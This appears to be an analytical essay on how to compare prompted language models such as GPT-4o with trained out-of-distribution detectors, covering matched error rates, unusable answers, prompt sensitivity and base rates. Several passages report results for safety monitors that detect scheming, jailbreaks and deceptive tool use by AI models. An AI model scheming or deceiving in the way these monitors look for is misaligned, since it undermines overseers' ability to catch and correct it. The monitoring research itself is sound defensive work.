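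A bootstrap over papers doesn't capture the variation from retraining a detector, which also changes its FPR, as TNT-OOD's results on Cora show. It also treats papers as independent. TNT-OOD smooths its scores along the links between papers, so its errors may well come in groups of linked papers. If so, resampling whole groups would give a wider and more accurate interval.

### Answers that fit no category

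The Cora prompt asks for a whole number from 0 to 4, but a model can write 7, a sentence or a refusal. In the ReGuide study, GPT-4o gave usable answers to 19,689 of 23,031 queries, or 85.49%. In 3,225 of the 3,342 failures, it replied that it couldn't identify the image. In some of these, it refused to process pictures of guns or underwear, which none of the open-weight models did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also named a class outside the list 1,940 times.

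Kim and colleagues dropped the unusable answers when they calculated AUROC and FPR95. A researcher could also count them as rejections, or score both detectors only on the inputs with usable answers. Suppose the language model in the worked example gave unusable answers for 50 of the 1,000 ID papers and 150 of the 1,000 OOD papers, and the original figures counted these as rejections. The table shows how the result changes, with the detector's FPR interpolated between its known points. The detector's FPR in the last row is an assumption, because it depends on which papers drop out.

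| Treatment of unusable answers | Model's TPR | Model's FPR | Detector's FPR at that TPR | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as rejections | 85.0% | 30.0% | 22.0% | 8.0 |
| Count as acceptances | 90.0% | 45.0% | 33.5% | 11.5 |
| Drop for the model only | 89.5% | 35.3% | 32.3% | 3.0 |
| Drop for both systems | 89.5% | 35.3% | 28.2% | 7.1 |

Dropping papers from the model's score only is the worst choice, because the two systems are then tested on different papers. If the model gives invalid answers mainly on hard papers, only the detector is scored on them. Dropping these papers for both systems is fair, but the result then applies only to papers for which the model gives a valid answer.

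Counting unusable answers as rejections seems the best default in most applications, because an input that the model couldn't classify would usually go to a person or a fallback, as a rejected input would. If the application would instead accept the input or ask again, the test should do the same.

The choice of how to count unusable answers matters a lot for GPT-4o. The published counts imply that it gave usable answers for 374 of the 400 ID images in the 5% sample. If unusable answers count as rejections, its TPR can be at most 93.5%, which is below the 95% that FPR95 requires. Its published FPR95 of 19.34% corresponds to accepting about 89% of all the ID images.

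ReGuide left more images without a usable answer. The published figures aren't fully consistent, but they put the share of ID images with usable answers at roughly 78% to 83%. The FPR of 4.02% at a TPR of 90% therefore corresponds to accepting only 70% to 75% of all ID images. ReGuide still helped GPT-4o separate ID from OOD images when it gave usable answers. On the 1,430 images that had usable answers in every setup, it cut the FPR at a TPR of 90% from 18.47% to 5.44%.

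Kim and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o did well by skipping hard images. OpenCLIP's FPR95 was 58.54% on the images that GPT-4o answered and 61.42% on all images. The answered images were therefore slightly easier, but this explains very little of GPT-4o's lead, since GPT-4o's FPR95 was 23.50%.

Only 5,707 images, about a quarter of the total, had usable answers from all the compared models. On these images, GPT-4o's FPR95 was 25.69% and OpenCLIP's was 63.06%, so GPT-4o's lead hardly changed. With a shared set, one unreliable model can remove a large part of the test for all the others. InternVL2-26B, for example, gave usable answers to only 62.68% of the queries. For a matched comparison between one language model and one detector, it makes more sense to drop only the inputs for which that language model gave no usable answer.

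A better prompt can prevent many faulty answers. With a basic prompt, InternVL2-76B gave 1,280 faulty answers on the 5% sample. The count fell to 849 with the addition of an example of an ID answer, to 631 with written guidelines, and to 147 with an example of an OOD answer. The researcher has to repeat the matching after changing the prompt.

### Wording and the order of the classes

The order of the classes can also affect the result. Kim and colleagues tested this with InternVL2-26B on a 5% sample. They had GPT-4o sort the 200 ID classes into groups such as birds, vehicles and musical instruments. For each ID image, they moved the group containing the correct class to the beginning or the end of the list. Compared with the original order, putting that group first raised both accuracy and AUROC, while putting it last or shuffling all the classes at random lowered both.

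They conclude that the model is biased towards classes that appear early in the list, perhaps because captions in its training data tend to mention the main object first. The test is good evidence of an order effect, but it can't be used to improve a detector because it requires the correct label. OOD images have no correct class to move, so they always got a random order, and part of the rise in AUROC therefore comes from giving only ID images a helpful list. The drop with random shuffling is more relevant in practice because shuffling doesn't require the label.

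Evidence on prompt wording is mixed. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that gave clear instructions and listed the labels, using models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 2% to 3% on average across the clear prompts and by 20% to 30% across the minimal ones. On text classification, clear instructions didn't always help, and on AG News they lowered accuracy when the researchers read the answer from the label probabilities. Adding two examples per class helped most consistently, but a detector that uses them is no longer zero-shot.

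*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) also attributes much of the variation to how researchers test models. It tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and found that rigid answer matching often marked correct answers as wrong because of their phrasing. Using another language model to judge the answers reduced the variation substantially. For OOD detection, this is another reason to inspect unusable answers before counting them.

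The Cora prompt lists its categories and specifies the format, so rewording it might have little effect on accuracy or benchmark performance, which are what these two studies measure. Its operating point could still move, because accuracy can stay the same when TPR and FPR change. With equal numbers of ID and OOD papers, a prompt with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 30% is right 77.5% of the time, and so is one with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 20%.

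*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) gives some reason to expect such movement, because it found that prompt templates influence a model's logits more than the questions do. If a template raised the logit for "none of them" equally for every paper, a log-odds score would still rank the papers in the same order, but the verdicts would shift towards rejection.

### Several prompts and the choice of the best

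Each prompt gives its own operating point, so a set of prompts from strict to lenient can trace part of a curve. A researcher can also count how many of, say, five prompts accept a paper and use the count as a soft score. The score has up to six levels and can be used to rank papers, but it takes five times as many model calls.

Testing many prompts and reporting only the best one makes the model look better than it is. Suppose ten prompts all have a true gap of 8 points to the detector, and each measured gap has a standard error of 2.4 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest of the ten measured gaps would average about 4.3 points. The prompts run on the same papers, so their errors will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the smallest gap would average about 5.4 points, which is still 2.6 too low:

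$$\text{expected smallest gap} \approx g - 1.54\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here σ is the standard error, ρ is the correlation, and 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Bootstrapping only the winning prompt doesn't correct this, because it starts from a gap that is already too small.

Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one part of the data and testing it once on the rest. If no OOD examples are available for choosing it, they can pick the prompt whose TPR on held-out ID papers is closest to a target, much as engineers set a detector's threshold. The comparison can also be biased against the language models. Wang and colleagues used ID classification accuracy to search over settings for the trained detectors, but published a single prompt for the language models. A similar search over prompts might have narrowed the gap.

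When answers are sampled, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models. The paper also notes that standard errors can be more than three times as large once they account for repeated answers to the same question. If a model is asked about 1,000 papers five times each and always gives the same answer for a given paper, the 5,000 answers contain no more information than the first 1,000.

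The bootstrap should therefore draw whole papers, each with all its answers from every run and prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrased questions. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the correct ones about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

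### What to report

A matched comparison should include:

- the language model's TPR and FPR for each split and prompt, with the numbers of ID and OOD inputs
- the detector's FPR at the same TPR, and the nearest real operating points if tied scores prevent an exact match
- a 95% interval for the gap, from a bootstrap that repeats the matching, and the variation between the detector's training runs
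- the number of unusable answers among ID and OOD inputs separately, and how the researchers counted them
- the full prompt, including the order of the classes, with the model version, sampling settings and number of runs
- how many prompts the researchers tried, and which data they used to choose one
- the verdict and score for every input, so that others can repeat the matching with different choices

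## What a matched comparison shows about reliability

In all four comparisons by Wang and colleagues, TNT-OOD accepted fewer OOD texts than the language model while accepting the same share of ID texts. These results show only that the trained detector did better at the language model's operating point on Cora and WikiCS, with one prompt and the versions of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash available at the time.

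This is still useful because anyone who gets only verdicts from a hosted model has to work at that single operating point. A detector that accepts as many ID texts but fewer OOD texts would be better for them, however much each kind of error matters to them.

However, a team can only build TNT-OOD if it has labelled examples of every accepted class and links between the texts, and it has to train the detector again for a new list of classes. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, measured how much a new list can matter for virtual assistants, which have to work out what a user is asking for. A classifier trained on one app's request types scored 0% on another app's, while a prompted language model scored about 94% on both. The classifier was also about a thousand times cheaper and faster to run, so it may well be the better choice for a list that rarely changes.

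### Whether language models are poor detectors

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models*, come close to the broader conclusion that language models are bad at OOD detection in general. They gave GPT-4o the ID classes of four collections, found that it recognised only about half of the OOD texts in most cases, and called it "unsuitable for high-stakes applications". The table compares GPT-4o with two trained detectors from the same study. Each cell gives the share of ID texts assigned the right class, followed by the share of OOD texts caught.

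| Collection | GPT-4o | GNNSafe | G²Pxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 72.2%, 58.1% | 79.1%, 62.9% | 85.7%, 72.5% |
| CiteSeer | 46.8%, 48.2% | 71.4%, 36.2% | 71.5%, 77.3% |
| WikiCS | 67.3%, 67.7% | 83.6%, 73.3% | 58.4%, 57.1% |
| DBLP | 84.3%, 56.8% | 93.9%, 47.3% | 65.9%, 62.6% |

GNNSafe detected a smaller share of the OOD texts than GPT-4o on CiteSeer and DBLP, so by the same reasoning it is unsuitable too. On WikiCS, GPT-4o beat G²Pxy on both the ID and OOD figures. None of these comparisons are matched. The ID figure also isn't a TPR, because it counts an ID text put in the wrong listed class as an error, while a TPR would count that text as accepted.

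The prompt may also have lowered GPT-4o's catch rate. For three of the four collections, Ma and colleagues designed a prompt with an instruction to call a text OOD only when highly confident. If the GPT-4o results come from that prompt, the low catch rate is partly due to this instruction.

The study's own method is good evidence that GPT-4o's OOD judgments are useful. It takes the texts that GPT-4o classifies as OOD, removes some likely mistakes, and trains a graph neural network on the rest together with labelled ID texts. On Cora, that network assigned 87.5% of ID texts to the right class and detected 95.7% of the OOD texts, the best overall result in the study. But the network also had the links between texts and the labels of half the ID texts, which GPT-4o lacked.

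### How much the extra information is worth

In the comparison with TNT-OOD, the language models likewise saw only the class names and one text at a time. Some of Wang and colleagues' other results give a rough idea of how much the links help. On Cora, they used the same classifier for the energy score and for GNNSafe, which averages that score along the links.

| Withheld Cora classes | FPR95, energy score | FPR95, GNNSafe |
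|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 49.10% | 36.03% |
| 1, 3, 4 | 47.59% | 42.47% |
| 2, 5, 6 | 66.52% | 57.39% |

The averaging lowered FPR95 by a mean of 9.1 points, about as much as TNT-OOD's lead over the language models on Cora. This reduction was measured at a TPR of 95%, so it can't simply be subtracted from that lead. It also leaves out part of the links' benefit, because the classifier behind both scores is itself a graph network. Still, the links could plausibly account for most of the lead.

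Links between papers don't always help a detector. On average across all the kinds of shift in the study, removing the smoothing step raised TNT-OOD's FPR95 on Cora from 25.71% to 44.67%. On Arxiv, a much larger collection of papers, removing it lowered FPR95 from 78.61% to 53.13%. Cora is therefore a favourable dataset for a detector that uses links.

Detectors seem to need labelled examples less than one might expect. *GLIP-OOD* (2025) presents a zero-shot detector that uses class names, texts and links but no labels. Across four collections, it beat supervised detectors when given the names of all the classes, though the OOD names are rarely available in practice. With only the ID names and some invented OOD names, it performed about as well as the supervised detectors.

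### Fairer tests

The simplest fair test gives both systems the same input. The researcher could train an ordinary text classifier without citation links and set the threshold on its energy score so that its TPR matches the language model's. Alternatively, the researcher could add the titles of the papers that each paper cites to the language model's prompt. Running both versions would show how much of the gap between the systems comes from the links.

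The effect of the labelled examples needs a separate test, which a researcher can run by putting a few in the prompt. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written text, uses three or five examples per prompt and, for its larger models, picks those most similar to the text being classified. If the trained detector has only ID examples, the prompt in an OOD test should also include only ID examples, because an OOD example gives the model information about what to reject.

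Xu and colleagues also tested trained detectors with fewer labels, limiting them to 10 or 5 per ID class. On Cora, GNNSafe's average AUROC was 84.05% with 10 labels per class and 79.29% with 5. This kind of test can show how many labels a user would need before training a detector works better than writing a prompt.

For PubMed, a collection of medical papers, the answer appears to be more than 10 per class. Xu and colleagues used several language models to classify 200 random papers as OOD or not, with a short prompt and a longer one. They published each model's AUROC and the share of papers it classified as OOD. The true share was 56% on Cora and 42% on PubMed. Both error rates can be calculated from these figures. In every row below, the results correspond to whole numbers of papers, which suggests that the calculation is right.

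| Collection | Model and prompt | ID papers accepted | OOD papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GPT-4o mini, short | 60 of 88 (68.2%) | 28 of 112 (25.0%) |
| Cora | GPT-4o mini, long | 66 of 88 (75.0%) | 31 of 112 (27.7%) |
| PubMed | GPT-4o mini, short | 116 of 116 (100%) | 83 of 84 (98.8%) |
| PubMed | GPT-4o mini, long | 108 of 116 (93.1%) | 19 of 84 (22.6%) |
| PubMed | DeepSeek-V3, short | 116 of 116 (100%) | 84 of 84 (100%) |
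| PubMed | DeepSeek-V3, long | 104 of 116 (89.7%) | 2 of 84 (2.4%) |

With the short prompt, DeepSeek-V3 accepted every PubMed paper, so it detected no OOD papers. With the long prompt, it accepted about nine in ten ID papers and almost no OOD papers. Testing only one of these prompts would have led to a badly wrong conclusion about language models in general.

These points also allow a comparison with the trained detectors. The lowest possible ROC curve through a point has an area of TPR × (1 − FPR), so any detector that could match GPT-4o mini with the long prompt on PubMed would need an AUROC of at least

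$$0.931 \times (1 - 0.226) \approx 0.72$$

With 10 labels per class, the seven detectors trained without a language model's help had average AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on PubMed, so GPT-4o mini's point lies above their curves on average. The same model had the opposite result on Cora and WikiCS.

The reversal is not conclusive, because the language models and the detectors were given different samples of papers, only 84 papers were OOD, and some detectors' results varied a lot between runs. The detectors also had very few labels. But the gap is large, and it is hard to reconcile with a general claim that prompted language models are poor OOD detectors.

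### Whether the model knows when it is unsure

The results also don't show whether the model can identify which of its answers are uncertain, because the protocol never prompted it to do so.

In the worked example, the model accepts 300 of 1,000 OOD papers. It might give nearly all of those 300 a probability of ID just above one half, and give the ID papers it accepts a probability close to one. Its probabilities would then be very useful for telling wrong acceptances from correct ones. If it instead gave every paper it accepts a probability close to one, they would be no use for this. The verdicts, FPR and matched comparison would be identical in both cases.

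Separating these cases requires a graded answer, which can come from token probabilities, as in *Detecting the Machine*, or from a stated confidence. Ma and colleagues prompted GPT-4o for a confidence with each verdict and used a cutoff of 0.7 to decide which texts to treat as OOD.

Feng and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B to rate its uncertainty, and the ratings made a poor safety monitor on their own. But combining them with the guard model raised average recall on unfamiliar failures from 31.3% to 34.0%, and recall on scheming from 37.1% to 47.7%. So even a fairly small model's stated uncertainty contained some information that the guard model's score lacked.

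### Other kinds of shift

Wang and colleagues tested the language models only on label shift, although they tested TNT-OOD on several other kinds. For some of these, the result of the comparison would be predictable. One kind rewires the links between papers without changing their text, so a language model given only the text cannot distinguish the ID and OOD versions of a paper. Its FPR therefore equals its TPR, apart from random variation. TNT-OOD's FPR95 on Cora was 6.50% for the strongest rewiring and 62.86% for the mildest.

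Another kind of test uses blends of the numerical vectors that represent the texts. Blending vectors produces no text to put in a prompt, so this test can't be run on the language model.

Where the text does change, the prompt matters more than the model. TNT-OOD had an FPR95 of 7.77% on Cora papers altered with synonyms and typing errors. A language model whose prompt lists only topics has no reason to reject these papers, so the gap between it and TNT-OOD would look very large. Adding an instruction to reject garbled text might close much of that gap, but the new prompt would have a new operating point and need its own comparison.

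A change of language can favour the prompted model. The prompted model that rated conversations against written principles flagged 2.2% of the harmless Swahili conversations from Feng and colleagues, while the monitor that used Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. This shows that the kind of shift can change which system makes more mistakes of a given type. It isn't a reason to prefer the prompted model, which was a much weaker monitor overall.

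### Newer models

GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. This delay is common. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, found that the median paper trails the best models by about one generation. Among 1,044 papers that tested a model capable of reasoning, only 2.2% stated in the abstract whether reasoning was on. The audit doesn't show whether a newer model would change any particular result. Similarly, the age of the matched comparison is a reason to repeat it, but doesn't show what a new comparison would find.

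The evidence from 2026 is encouraging for language models but not conclusive. Rodrigues and Vas compared Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier. On ATIS, a collection of requests about air travel, the classifier was right 95.9% of the time and Claude 84.1%. On CLINC150, their accuracies were 89.1% and 88.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

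They list out-of-scope detection among the language model's advantages. Claude caught 85.6% of the requests that fit no listed type, an FPR of 14.4% with ID as the positive class. The classifier caught a smaller share, but a matched comparison would also need the share of in-scope requests that each system accepted.

A new matched test should also update the trained detector. Wang and colleagues tried TNT-OOD with two small text encoders, and its average FPR95 on Cora over several kinds of shift was 24.91% with one and 33.61% with the other. This difference is nearly as large as the detector's lead over the language models on Cora. Comparing a 2026 language model with a detector that uses a 2020 encoder would bias the test in the language model's favour.

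### Contaminated tests and ambiguous labels

Memorized labels could make the language model look better than it is. Cora, WikiCS and PubMed are public, including their labels, so a model that was trained on them may have partly memorized which class a text belongs to. This is especially likely for WikiCS, because its texts are Wikipedia articles and its labels come from Wikipedia's categories.

If memory helped the language models in Wang and colleagues' comparison and the models still lost, their disadvantage on unfamiliar texts would probably be larger. Contamination is a more serious problem for results in which the language model wins, including the ones on PubMed and CLINC150. It also complicates comparisons over time, since a newer model's training data is more likely to include the same test sets.

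Feng and colleagues point out that safety failures new to today's models will probably appear in the next generation's training data, so a fixed test soon loses its value. To check that their own restricted training set didn't contain the failures in the test, they had a language model search samples of it. The model usually reported matches in under 1% of cases, and most of these were its own errors. The researchers also found that training on one of two sets of deceptive tool-use conversations improved detection of the other, so removing exact copies of the test data may not be enough.

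Outsiders can't restrict what a hosted model trains on, but they can test it on papers published after its training data ends, using new human labels that are kept private. If the model does much worse on these than on equally difficult papers from Cora, memorization is a likely explanation.

Ambiguous labels probably hurt the language model more than a trained detector. The detector learns from examples how a benchmark separates neural networks from probabilistic methods, while the language model has to infer this from the topic names. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 OOD papers in the worked example fit a listed topic just as well as their official one. The language model accepts all 100, and the detector, having learned the convention, accepts 50. The table shows how leaving out these papers changes the FPRs.

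| OOD papers counted | Language model | Detector | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 300 (30.0%) | 220 (22.0%) | 8.0 |
| The 900 clear cases | 200 (22.2%) | 170 (18.9%) | 3.3 |

More than half of the gap came from papers on which a reasonable person could agree with the language model's answer. Whether to exclude these papers depends on how the detector will be used. A library that has always filed Bayesian neural networks under probabilistic methods wants a detector that follows this rule, so for that library the score-based detector's advantage is real. Adding the rule to the language model's prompt would make the comparison fairer.

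### From winning a comparison to being usable

A detector can have the lower FPR at a matched TPR and still be of little use. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. A language model with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 30% flags 70 of the OOD inputs. It also flags 15% of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 1,485, so only 4.5% of its 1,555 flags are correct. The score-based detector, with an FPR of 22% at the same TPR, flags 78 OOD inputs and the same number of ID inputs, so 5.0% of its flags are correct.

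If a person spends two minutes on each flag, reviewing the flags from either system takes about 52 hours. The better detector finds eight more OOD inputs for an extra 16 minutes of review, which is clearly worth the time, but the total workload may be unacceptable with either detector.

The problem is the rarity of OOD inputs. If π is the share of inputs that are ID, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})}{(1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR}) + \pi(1-\text{TPR})}$$

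The table applies this to three mixes of inputs. The last column uses the detector's other known operating point from the worked example, where the TPR is 95% and the FPR is 45%.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Language model | Detector at 85% TPR | Detector at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 34.1% | 36.6% | 55.0% |
| 50% | 82.4% | 83.9% | 91.7% |

Benchmarks tend to have OOD rates close to the one in the last row. About 48% of the papers in one of the Cora splits are OOD, and at that rate both systems look quite good. If 1% of papers were OOD, only about 9% of DeepSeek-V3's flags would be correct, even with its excellent result on PubMed, because it rejected one in ten ID papers.

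When OOD inputs are rare, changing the threshold helps more than switching to a detector that is slightly better at the same TPR. Setting the threshold for a TPR of 95% doubles the share of flags that are correct, although the detector then misses 45 OOD inputs instead of 22. A user who has only the language model's verdicts can't make this trade-off without rewriting the prompt.

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how much work each flag creates. If a virtual assistant responds to a flag by asking the user to rephrase the request, 1,485 unnecessary questions may be tolerable. Flagging lowers the OOD share of accepted inputs from 1% to about 0.36% with the language model and 0.26% with the detector. The same error rates are probably unworkable if each flag goes to a specialist.

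Safety monitors are usually set up to catch rare events. The best combined monitor in Feng and colleagues' main test caught 70.0% of jailbreaks with a 1% false-alarm rate on familiar safe conversations. With 100 jailbreaks among 10,000 conversations, that would mean 70 correct flags and 99 false alarms, so about 41% of flags would be correct. But this assumes the safe conversations are all familiar, and the same monitor flagged 97.8% of the harmless Swahili conversations. If 500 of the 9,900 safe conversations were in Swahili, false alarms would rise to 583 and only about 11% of flags would be correct.

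Whether a given level is good enough depends on costs, which can also change which system is better when the TPRs differ. In the invented factory example from Dyrland and colleagues, the less accurate classifier made more money. With a different set of gains and losses, the more accurate one earns more, at $7.30 per component against $4.70. The costs don't have to be exact, since estimates with errors as large as 20% of the highest value at stake still ranked more pairs of classifiers correctly than the popular measures Dyrland and colleagues tested, including the area under the ROC curve.
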